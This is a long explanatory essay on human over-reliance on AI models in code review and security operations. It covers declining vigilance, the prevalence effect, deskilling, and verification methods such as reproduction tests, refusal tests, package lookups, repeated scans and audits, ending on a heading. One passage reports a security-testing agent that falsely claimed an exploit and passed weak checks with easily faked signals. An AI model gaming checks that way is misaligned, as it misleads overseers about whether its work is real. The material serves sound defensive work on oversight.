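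Agreement among engineers does harm when their shared answer is wrong and the team relies on them to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose three engineers each review the same 100 vulnerable functions, and a flaw gets through only if all three miss it. Working unaided, each engineer spots 80% of the flaws, and their misses are independent. The chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so on average fewer than one of the 100 flaws gets through.

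The engineers then start to use the same model, which spots 90% of the flaws. If they always accept its answer, each engineer's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But they now all miss the same ten flaws, and ten get through. Suppose instead that each engineer independently catches 30% of the model's misses and never rejects a correct warning:

| How the three engineers work | Flaws each engineer spots | Flaws that all three miss, out of 100 |
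|---|---|---|
| Unaided, with independent misses | 80 | 0.8 |
| Always accept the model's answer | 90 | 10 |
| Each catches 30% of the model's misses | 93 | 3.4 |

In the last row, every engineer does considerably better than before, but the team lets through about four times as many flaws. To match the team's unaided record, each engineer would have to catch about 57% of the flaws the model misses. A study that measured only individual accuracy would report an improvement in both rows that involve the model.

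The example overstates how well unaided engineers would do together, because real people also miss some of the same flaws. If five of the 100 flaws are too obscure for anyone to spot unaided, those five get through however many engineers review the code. A model that recognises those five could make the team safer even if everyone relied on it.

A better model also reduces the problem. If it misses only one flaw in 100, three engineers who always accept its answers will miss only that one, which is close to the result of three independent reviews. But the second and third engineers then add nothing to the first one's review.

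## How checking declines as a tool proves reliable

An engineer whose model rarely makes mistakes rarely finds anything to correct. Suppose every check for several weeks confirms the model's answer. Then the engineer is late for a meeting and merges a change without checking it. Nothing bad happens, so skipping the next check feels safer, and after a few months the engineer checks only the changes that look odd.

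Skipping a check saves time immediately, while any harm usually stays hidden. In the earlier example, 10% of changes are flawed and 5% of those flaws are discovered within a year. At those rates, an engineer who skips checks on 50 changes has a 78% chance of hearing about no problems with them that year, even though about five are flawed.

### What security staff report

A SOC manager gave Thurner and colleagues a similar account, as a prediction rather than a description of something that had happened. People will learn to trust a model in daily life and start using it at work. They will skip one review because it is easier, "and then they skip it again and again", until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over.

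The 25 participants came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers and managers. The researchers interviewed them between January 2025 and April 2026 and published the results in August 2026. They defined five risks for the participants to rate: false outputs, bias, performance that worsens over time, data leaks and over-reliance. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

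Most participants attributed over-reliance to human factors, and Thurner and colleagues list seven. Two match the sequence above. Constant use weakens people's ability to check independently, and growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance. Time pressure and fatigue also encourage people to accept an answer without checking it. Analysts with little expertise trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do, and a coherent explanation can make a wrong answer convincing. People also feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

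Earlier studies of security operations centers (SOCs) had mostly recorded complaints about false alarms. As these practitioners handed more work to models, their concern went "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", as one security chief put it, and they worried more about real attacks that a model might dismiss.

The participants anticipated a gradual slide into unreviewed decisions, but they had experienced less of it than they feared. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, while others described checking by experienced colleagues as standard practice. These accounts are perceptions, since nobody measured how often anyone checked, and people may overstate their diligence to an interviewer. The researchers had included over-reliance in a list they showed participants, which may have made it seem more important, although participants had raised concerns of their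 own before they saw the list.

In online discussions, practitioners show more suspicion than complacency. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 892 posts about language models in security operations, written on three Reddit forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative. One poster complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting a model's behaviour as dealing with incidents. Only five posts described systems that handled whole classes of task with minimal human involvement.

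Among posts that discussed adoption, the share describing active use still rose, from 27% between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% over the next 11 months. One team let a model handle frequent, low-impact alerts and sent only the outliers to people. A senior analyst wrote that a model had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than two. The analyst's team still reviewed the model's work before acting, but two minutes leaves little time for an independent investigation.

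The manager predicted that checking would decline after a run of good answers. Many of the Reddit posters hadn't had such a run, so their suspicion doesn't contradict the prediction. Most were also using models from 2025 or earlier. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and people with a complaint may be more likely to post. They counted opinions at different times and didn't follow any one person's checking habits.

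### How often users approve a coding agent's requests

Usage records are better evidence of habits than interviews. Many coding agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file, and the software can log each answer. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. If 93% of the requests were sound, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. To measure inattention, researchers would have to insert requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

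In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), newer users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. People who distrusted the agent may also have given it up early, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

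Watching an agent for trouble can make sense when its mistakes are visible, such as editing the wrong file or repeating a failing command. It is much less useful for the password-reset function, where the agent could write the code, run the tests and finish without any sign that a line was missing.

### Why people miss rare errors

An engineer who keeps checking every output may still miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. Trained radiologists and transport security officers show the effect too.

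When targets are rare, people become less willing to say that one is present, so they find fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Expectation seems to matter more than the kind of target. *You shall not pass* reports that people checking identities made more errors on whichever photographs were rarer, mismatched or matching.

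Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the effect by having participants handle 300 emails in a simulated office job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell increasingly fast as attacks became rarer. The researchers called this a "prevalence paradox", in which automatic defences that stop most attacks leave people worse at spotting the rest.

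In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment, first reported in 2021, in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells in medical images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though the researchers had told them the percentage. Taking the majority vote of seven students did not lower the miss rate and appeared to raise it slightly. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of the group will probably miss it too.

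Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images to be labeled, and the researchers varied how often they appeared in the practice images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images showed them. This suggests that the effect depends partly on what reviewers have recently seen, and that a review process could use this.

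None of these experiments tested engineers reading a model's answers, and reading code differs from searching an image. An engineer can run the code, while a baggage screener usually has only a picture. A test with two accounts would expose the reset flaw no matter how rare such flaws are. The prevalence effect is therefore a greater concern for checks that consist only of reading and judging, such as reviewing a closed alert or an incident summary.

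### Fewer errors and more output

A better model can reduce checking and still leave a team safer. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Twenty errors escape. A newer model is wrong only 1% of the time, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 30% of its errors, so seven escape. The team is better off, unless it uses the faster model to produce five times as much:

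| Outputs | Error rate | Wrong outputs | Share caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 80% | 10 |

The catch rates are illustrative, but a rate of 30% is plausible. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

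The example also shows why it is hard for reviewers to stay alert. They find one error in every 12 or 13 outputs from the older model, but only one in every 333 from the newer one. If each review takes five minutes, the reading time per error found rises from about one hour to nearly 28.

Each output is still safer than before, since the chance that it contains an undetected error has fallen from 2% to 0.7%. The total number of undetected errors rises only if volume grows more than about 2.9 times. Whether that makes the organisation less safe depends on what the extra output replaces. If engineers would otherwise have written those 4,000 changes by hand and made their own mistakes, 35 escaped errors may be an improvement. If the changes would not have existed, the extra errors are a new risk. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that over-reliance would not matter if models never made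 errors. That is true, but a model that makes very few errors can still cause more total harm if people use it enough.

Some decline in checking is reasonable. The previous inequality treated a check as something an engineer either does or skips, but engineers can also check for longer or shorter periods. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models that choice. Let q be the model's error rate, κ the average time needed to find an error that is present, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time it costs later if it escapes. Assume that each extra minute of checking has the same chance of exposing an error that is still there. A worker who knows q and wants to minimise total time should then check for

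V = κ · ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

and should not check at all when q is below q₀.

In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, R is ten minutes and c is ten hours, so q₀ is about 0.85%. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, the ideal worker checks each output for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the errors. When the model is wrong 1% of the time, the worker checks for about 50 seconds and catches 15%. In both cases, about 8.5 errors escape per 1,000 outputs. The better model saves time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only after the error rate drops below 0.85%. The exact match depends on how people are assumed to find errors, and under some other assumptions the number of escaped errors changes as the model improves.

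In this theory, checking less becomes a mistake when a worker trusts the model more than its error rate justifies. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and the worker believes the figure is 1%. The worker saves about 12 minutes of checking per output, but about 85 errors escape per 1,000 outputs instead of 8.5. Counting those errors, the worker has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per output on average. A worker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about seven minutes.

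An engineer who has seen few errors can easily be that wrong. The engineer in the earlier example inferred an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 10%. In Lijo's example, this engineer would stop checking entirely, and all 100 errors per 1,000 outputs would go undetected. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%, the engineer would need to audit 352 outputs thoroughly and find no errors.

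Lijo has not tested the theory on people. In his one experiment, a model reviewed briefs that another model had drafted. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

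People who rarely check may also become worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about industrial plants and other largely automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. The operator then faces the most unusual situations, which demand more skill than routine work, but has had little practice because the machine does the routine work.

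Bainbridge observed that the first operators of an automated plant still had the skills they had learned by running it manually, but that their successors would not. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

The same problem could arise in security operations. Nath and colleagues point out that reviewing a model's work takes expertise, which analysts have traditionally built through the entry-level work that models are now taking over. In 28 posts, practitioners discussed where models might replace people, and many thought entry-level jobs were the most exposed. One wrote that their company had let go of all eight of its entry-level SOC analysts. Automated procedures handled nearly all of their work, and an AI tool later took over the last manual task, reviewing phishing reports. An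 analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the loss of skill to people forgetting how to read paper maps, and feared a generation of staff who could not work without a model.

The best-known measurement bearing on these predictions about skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The result still suggests that even experts might lose skill within months.

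Models can also help people learn. In 20 of the posts that Nath and colleagues analysed, practitioners described asking models to explain unfamiliar commands or error messages. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that a model-based training system had made it much faster to bring in new staff. Faster training doesn't show whether those staff can recognise a wrong answer from the model. Some participants thought only experts could do this reliably, which is a problem if novices also gain the most from using a model.

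### Whether models should lean towards false alarms

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err on the side of raising an alarm. An analyst can investigate a false alarm and discard it, while a missed attack may give the attacker weeks inside the network. This is a good argument when people have time to investigate the extra alarms.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alerts after seeing many false ones. SOC staff complained about it long before language models, although practitioners in one earlier interview study did not consider false alarms a main problem. Practitioners on Reddit liked models partly because they remove false alarms. But one of the managers interviewed said a model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information showing that they were routine.

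Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of which belong to attacks, and its analysts can investigate 150 properly. A balanced model passes on eight of the attack alerts and 1% of the harmless ones. A cautious model passes on an average of 9.5 attack alerts and 10% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented:

| | Balanced model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts passed to analysts, out of 10 | 8 | 9.5 |
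| Harmless alerts passed to analysts | 100 | 999 |
| Share of passed alerts that are real | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Attack alerts the analysts investigate | 8 | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that the analysts pick 150 of the cautious model's alerts at random. They would need to investigate about 850 a day to do as well as they did with the balanced model. The prevalence effect could lower their results further, because real attacks are much rarer among these alerts. They would do better than 1.4 if they had a good way to rank the alerts by urgency.

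The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action taken in response. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account was not a big problem, since an administrator could unlock it the next day, and that acting too late was the bigger danger. A manager worried that a model might wrongly isolate a critical server or block a business partner.

A model can also miss fewer attacks by judging the evidence better, as the redesigned system that Tsegai and colleagues tested did. Assuming it sent a person every attack alert it didn't miss, about 95% of the alerts it sent were real attacks. But attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test, and such high precision would be much harder to achieve if they made up only one in 1,000.

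When an engineer asks a model about a single password-reset function, a false alarm wastes perhaps half an hour, but a false assurance could lead to someone losing their account. It therefore makes sense for the model to lean towards warnings. If the same model comments on every change the engineer makes, most of its warnings will be about code that is fine, and the engineer may soon stop reading them.

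## Checks that settle whether an answer is right

An engineer who no longer reads a model's warnings closely needs checks whose results don't depend on how alert or trusting the engineer is that day. Running the password-reset function with two accounts is one, because the second account's password either changes or stays the same. Such checks compare an output with ground truth. Each can expose some kinds of error and leaves others hidden:

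| The model's output | The check | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| "This code is vulnerable" | Reproduce the problem in a test environment | A false alarm |
| "This code is safe" | Test requests that the code must refuse | A false assurance |
| "Install this package" | Look up the name in the live registry | An invented name |
| "Nothing found" | Repeat the scan, or run it on code with known flaws | A false assurance, or the tool's miss rate |
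| Any output the team has accepted | Examine a random sample thoroughly | Errors that nobody has noticed |

### Reproducing a reported vulnerability

If a model reports that an input lets outsiders read private files, an engineer can send that input to a copy of the software in an isolated test environment and see whether a private file comes back. Doing this by hand for hundreds of reports is too slow, and letting the model check its own attempts can bring false alarms back. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that reported reading a server's password file. It had actually read the password file on its own machine because of a quoting mistake in its command.

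Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. In his solution, the agent supplies evidence in a form he specifies, and an ordinary program with no AI in it tests that evidence. If the agent flags a possible way for outsiders to run commands in a database, it must provide two requests that would make the database pause, one for one second and the other for five. The program then sends both requests itself and times the replies, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation sounds.

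Testers can also plant canaries, which are random strings, in places outsiders should be unable to reach, such as a protected file. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly got in, because it is very unlikely to have guessed it. At the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from a mass scan that used such checks, and had about 650 more issues left to report.

The checking program needs careful design. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases where an agent passed a check without finding a real flaw, because the program accepted a signal that was easy to fake. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms, but it also rejects some real flaws that the agent can't demonstrate in the required form. Even a canary doesn't prevent one kind of false alarm. Some home storage devices are designed to let users read every file, so an agent that reads a file on one of them hasn't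 found a flaw.

XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* argues that smarter models will still need outside validation because a model has no direct access to ground truth. This seems too strong for agents, which can run software and observe the result. Dolan-Gavitt is more cautious than his company and accepts that models may learn to verify their own findings. Even then, an automatic check would often require few resources and would not depend on the model being right.

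A successful reproduction is strong evidence that a report is true, but a failed one proves much less. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned 14 programs and obtained evidence from running the software, such as a crash, for 644 of 2,933 findings, or 22%. Some of the other 78% were presumably false alarms. Others may have been real flaws in software the system could not set up properly, so it records "could not be tested" separately from "not exploitable". A team that discards every report it can't reproduce will miss some real flaws.

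Wu and colleagues use a similar test for fixes. They run the attack on the original program, where it must succeed, and on the patched program, where it must fail. Then they remove the patch and confirm that the attack works again. Without this last step, a patch that broke the program would pass. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but 12 were for practice programs, and the researchers relied on the agent's own transcript instead of rerunning the tests. Passing also shows only that the patch blocks the attack they tried, and a slightly different input may still exploit the same flaw.

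### Testing what the code must refuse

Developers often test whether software does what an honest user wants. The reset function passes those tests, since its fault appears only when it accepts a request that it should refuse. Most of the useful tests for it are therefore refusals, which the engineer can take from OWASP's list of requirements:

| Request | Correct result | What the engineer's function does |
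|---|---|---|
| Valid token, owner's username | Password changes | Changes the password |
| Valid token, another person's username | Refusal | Changes the other person's password |
| Token that someone has already used | Refusal | Refuses |
| Expired token | Refusal | Refuses |
| No token | Refusal | Refuses |

The first test is necessary because a function that refused everything would pass the other four. Each refusal test should also log in with the old password afterwards, in case the function displays an error message but changes the password anyway. Once the engineer has added the missing check, temporarily deleting it should make the second test fail, which confirms that the test covers the check.

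Which refusals are tested matters more than how many. A model that missed the link between token and user when it reviewed the function may miss it again when it writes the tests, and a long list of passing tests would then look like strong evidence without checking that link. Starting from an outside list of requirements reduces this risk, but no list is complete. For example, none of the five tests above would reveal a predictable token generator.

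Dolan-Gavitt's team used canaries to run refusal tests on a larger scale. They planted some by hand in places such as other users' private profiles, then let an agent look for a way in. This uncovered a flaw in Redmine, a project management program, that let users bypass its access rules. Dolan-Gavitt considers flaws of this type, including the one in the reset function, hard to validate automatically. A person usually has to decide who should be able to see or change what.

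After that decision, little work remains, because the tests run automatically on every later change to the code, including changes that an engineer in a hurry would have merged without reading.

### Looking up suggested packages

Much software depends on packages, ready-made code that developers download by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. An attacker who knows which names a model tends to invent can register one and upload malicious code under it, and anyone who follows the model's suggestion will then install that code. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

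For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov asked each of five models nearly 40,000 programming questions in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models mentioned were invented. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package, so an engineer who asked 100 such questions would expect two or three answers with one. An earlier study asked models from 2024 the same questions and found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Commercial models had improved little by Churilov's test, but the one open-weight model in it, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%.

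Churilov tested models without web access. According to TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, coding agents that can search the web invent about half as many names, though they still produce one or two on some complex requests.

Looking up a package name in the registry takes seconds and shows whether anyone has registered it. The lookup has to use the live registry. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used lists from 2025 and reported rates of invented packages of 4.6–6.1%. The November 2026 version checks the names against the live registries and makes other corrections, which together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Some of the packages counted as invented already existed when the models named them. More often, the model had written a correct import statement (the line that loads a package) for a package with a different name. For example, code that uses the package scikit-image imports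 "skimage".

A package that exists may still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 823 package suggestions from locally run coding models, and an automatic classifier flagged 179 of them. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI, and the rest existed but had metadata that looked suspicious. One of the existing packages was skimage. An engineer who sees `import skimage` and installs the package of that name would get this one instead of scikit-image. A flag doesn't prove malice, and the classifier's confidence that this package was a fake was only slightly above 50%.

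Within about six months, people registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented package names in Churilov's data, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Older names are also a risk, since the five models suggested at least 23 that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A lookup will expose an invented name only until an attacker registers it. Following a link from the project's own documentation is safer, because it leads to the package its developers publish.

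### When a scan finds nothing

When a model reports no flaws, the engineer has no input to try and so nothing to reproduce. The engineer can run the scan again, since the same model may miss a flaw on one run and detect it on the next.

Simecek, Cadek and Buran of AISLE, a company that develops AI vulnerability scanners, measured this effect in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They chose 50 publicly known vulnerabilities that models detect only some of the time, and had 50 models look for each one ten times, 25,000 attempts in all. The strongest model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 in a single pass. Since it missed nearly half, one clean scan by even the best model is weak evidence that code has no flaws like these. The result can't serve as a miss rate for ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately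 left out flaws that models always or never find.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of detecting a particular flaw on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all miss it is 0.7^k, so five runs will all miss the flaw 17% of the time.

Real runs tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A model that misreads a function once is more likely to misread it again, so each failure lowers the chance that the next run will succeed. *Silent Failures* describes this with a parameter κ, which it estimates at about 6.8. If κ has its usual meaning in this kind of model, the chance that all k runs miss the flaw is the product of

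(0.7κ + i) / (κ + i), for i = 0, 1, …, k − 1

The smaller κ is, the more alike the runs are:

| Number of runs | All miss, if runs are independent | All miss, if κ = 6.8 | All miss, if every run gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 26% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% | 70% |

In the middle case, a fifth run that follows four misses has only about a 19% chance of finding the flaw.

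Using several models can help, because they don't all miss the same flaws. *Silent Failures* set a target of at least an 80% chance of finding 45 of the 50 vulnerabilities. Running the strongest model repeatedly until it reached the target cost $41, while a mix of cheap models reached it for less than $1. The advantage was much smaller in Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues' *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested ten inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered. One pass from each of four models found 68 of them on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model.

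Some flaws go undetected however many times a scan is repeated. Simecek and colleagues told ten models which files to examine, but all ten missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities on all four passes, even with a background briefing on the code. Wu and colleagues ran the same scan ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing package, with 21 flaws that were later disclosed. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. For 16 of the flaws, the system's earlier stages never passed the relevant code to the model, often because they had no rule for that kind of weakness, so more runs would not have found them.

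Each extra run also adds reports to check. Wu and colleagues' ten scans produced 243 different findings, but only 56 appeared in every scan. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) compared models' findings in JavaScript code with those of a conventional scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 161 findings that the scanner did not report, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs. Of the 158 Claude findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five.

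An engineer can get better evidence about whether a one-off finding is right by trying to reproduce it, although this takes longer than discarding it. Discarding every finding that appears only once would remove many false alarms, but it could also have removed the new kernel flaw that Heelan picked out from dozens of wrong reports.

### Planting known flaws

Repeated scans don't reveal how many flaws are left. An engineer can estimate that by running the tool on code with known flaws and counting how many it misses. Heelan ran this kind of test with a single flaw, which he had found by hand, and repeated it a hundred times. A team could use 20 flaws in a copy of the code that will never reach users, perhaps by putting back bugs it has since fixed.

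Suppose the tool reports 14 of the 20 planted flaws, or 70%, along with seven real ones that nobody knew about. If real flaws are equally hard to find, those seven are about 70% of a total of ten, so about three remain. With only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so between one and eight real flaws could remain.

The weak point is the assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant flaws they understand well, and a model may also find those easier to detect. If the tool detects real flaws only half as often as planted ones, the seven real flaws it found are 35% of the total, and 13 remain undetected.

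Instead of inventing flaws, researchers can test a system on an old version of a program whose flaws later came to light. Wu and colleagues did this with wolfSSL, a package for encrypted communication, using 64 flaws that its developers disclosed after the chosen version. Their own system found 33 (52%). Three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, found 22, 15 and 3. All four systems missed the same 21 flaws. The OpenAI system used GPT-5.5 and the other two used Claude Opus 4.8, so these three systems missed between 66% and 95% of the flaws even with strong models from 2026. The comparison covers only one program, and Wu and colleagues counted a flaw as found if a report named the right function, which is generous. They also chose the test in which their own system came first.

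The initial test set had only nine flaws, and Anthropic's system found none of them. A tool with a 28% detection rate would miss all nine about one time in 20, so a team that judged the system useless from this result might have been wrong. On the larger set, the system found 23% of the flaws.

### Auditing a random sample

The engineer who heard of one flaw in 200 accepted changes, when 20 were flawed, had a biased sample because most flaws never came to light. The direct remedy is to choose some accepted changes at random and examine each one thoroughly, whether or not it looks suspicious. A random audit includes the cases that the usual record leaves out, as dummy bullets would have done for Wald.

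If the engineer audits 30 of the 200 changes and catches every flaw in them, the audit will expose three flaws on average. The chance that it exposes none is about 3%, compared with a 36% chance of hearing of no flaws in a year of waiting.

An audit that finds nothing also sets an upper limit on the error rate. If a share q of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all right is (1 − q) to the power of n. To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean audit one time in 20, set this equal to 0.05:

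(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 for the error rate q, using the fact that ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. With no errors in 60 cases, the rate is below 5% at that confidence level, and with none in 300 it is below 1%.

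If an audit catches only a share a of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(a · n). With an audit that catches half of all errors, 300 clean results show only that the error rate is below 2%. If the auditor overlooks the same kind of error as the engineer, a is zero for that kind, and the audit gives no information about it. Auditors who tested every reset function with one account could pass 300 that all have the flaw in the example. Asking the same model again could have a similar effect.

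A team can estimate the share of flaws its auditors catch by planting known flaws among the changes they audit, without telling them which ones. It can also have the auditors use a different method from the engineers, such as running refusal tests if the engineers only read the changes.

Thorough audits are expensive: if each takes a specialist three hours at $100 an hour, 60 cost $18,000 and 300 cost $90,000. Few engineers could justify that expense for their own work, but a team of ten that pools its changes needs only six audits per engineer to reach 60. The team should sample security changes separately, because 300 clean audits of mostly log-sorting scripts would be little evidence about login code. The result applies only to the model and the kind of work sampled. If a new model arrives every few months, a team may never collect 300 audits of the same one, and a limit of 5% may be the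 best it can get.

### Checking closed alerts

Random audits work badly for alert triage because attacks are rare. In the earlier example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of which belong to attacks. Suppose a faulty model closes them all. An analyst who audits 300 of the closed alerts at random has a 74% chance of picking none of the ten. If that happens, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of closed alerts that are attacks. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since 1% would be 100 attack alerts a day.

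Planted cases are more informative here. If the SOC stages attacks that generate 60 varied alerts and the model closes none of them, its miss rate on similar attacks is probably below 5%. A test from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment shows that the variety is essential.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a fixed procedure for investigating an alert. A model first chooses from a set of prepared log searches and picks keywords to look for, and ordinary code runs the searches. The model then summarises the results and, in a separate step, gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round. For comparison, the researchers had the same models give a verdict from only the alert and a brief overview of the logs. The alert read "Suspicious behaviour". They used half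 an hour of logs from an attack on a web server and half an hour of logs from a quiet period, and ran each model 100 times on both:

| Model | Attack judged malicious, without → with the procedure | Attack judged benign | Quiet period judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% → 94% | 1% → 0% | 14% → 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% → 81% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
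| Qwen3 30B | 0% → 95% | 35% → 3% | 63% → 85% |

The remaining verdicts were "uncertain", apart from two runs that called the quiet period malicious. According to the paper's text, all the models wrongly called the attack benign without the procedure, but its figures show that two of the four almost always answered "uncertain", which is reasonable for a model given only an overview. The improvement probably comes largely from giving the models relevant evidence from the logs, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the fixed steps.

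GPT-5-mini judged the attack correctly all 100 times, but it called every quiet period uncertain, so a SOC that used it would still have to investigate every harmless alert. The 100 correct verdicts imply a failure rate of at most about 3% on that one attack, but they are very weak evidence about how it would do on others. Measuring that would require 100 different attacks. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Eilertsen and colleagues present the procedure as a proof of concept.

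Combining different methods of investigation is another way to catch more attacks. The five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues first tested often missed attack alerts, but only 26 of the 225 were missed by all five. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed fewer than ten of the same alerts. A SOC that investigated every alert flagged by at least one design would have caught 199 attack alerts, or 88%, and also investigated 143 harmless ones. That is 27% of all the alerts. The researchers' redesigned system caught more of the attack alerts and sent fewer alerts to people.

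A simpler check deals with empty searches. In 211 of the 602 cases in which one of the five designs wrongly dismissed an attack alert, its searches had returned no records. Before treating an empty result as a sign that an alert is harmless, an analyst can run the same search for an event known to be in the logs, such as their own login that morning. If that also returns nothing, the search doesn't work, and the alert should stay open.

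## Human review and the conditions under which it catches errors

Automatic checks can't settle everything, so someone still has to decide whether a closed alert, an incident summary or a change to the login code is acceptable. Many companies put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must examine or approve an output before it takes effect. Suppose the engineer's company requires a colleague to approve the password-reset function. At the end of the day, the colleague reads the model's note that tokens are random, short-lived and single-use, sees that the tests pass, and approves the change. The company now has a record of human review, although the review hasn't made the function any safer.

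### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides effective oversight into monitoring (noticing when a system goes wrong) and intervention (being able to stop it or change its output). Reviewers need time, competence and evidence to monitor a system, and authority to intervene.

Curl's security team needed several hours to check five reports about code it knew well. A reviewer who has five minutes to read a long change can comment on its style but probably can't work out who may use which token. More time wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that a token has to belong to one account.

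The reviewer also needs evidence that is independent of the model's account of its own work. The colleague read the same three true statements that had persuaded the engineer, so the second approval added almost nothing to the first. A test with two accounts would have provided independent evidence. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent for a university's SOC that logs every search it makes, so that an analyst can compare its report with the records it found. The log is much better than a summary alone, but the agent also chose the searches, so an analyst who wants to know what it overlooked has to run at least one search of their own.

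Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse approval. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that people without the power to intervene may be unable to correct an output. A reviewer may also formally have that power but rarely use it, for example if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification and an argument about the release date.

### Ability to tell good from bad, and readiness to object

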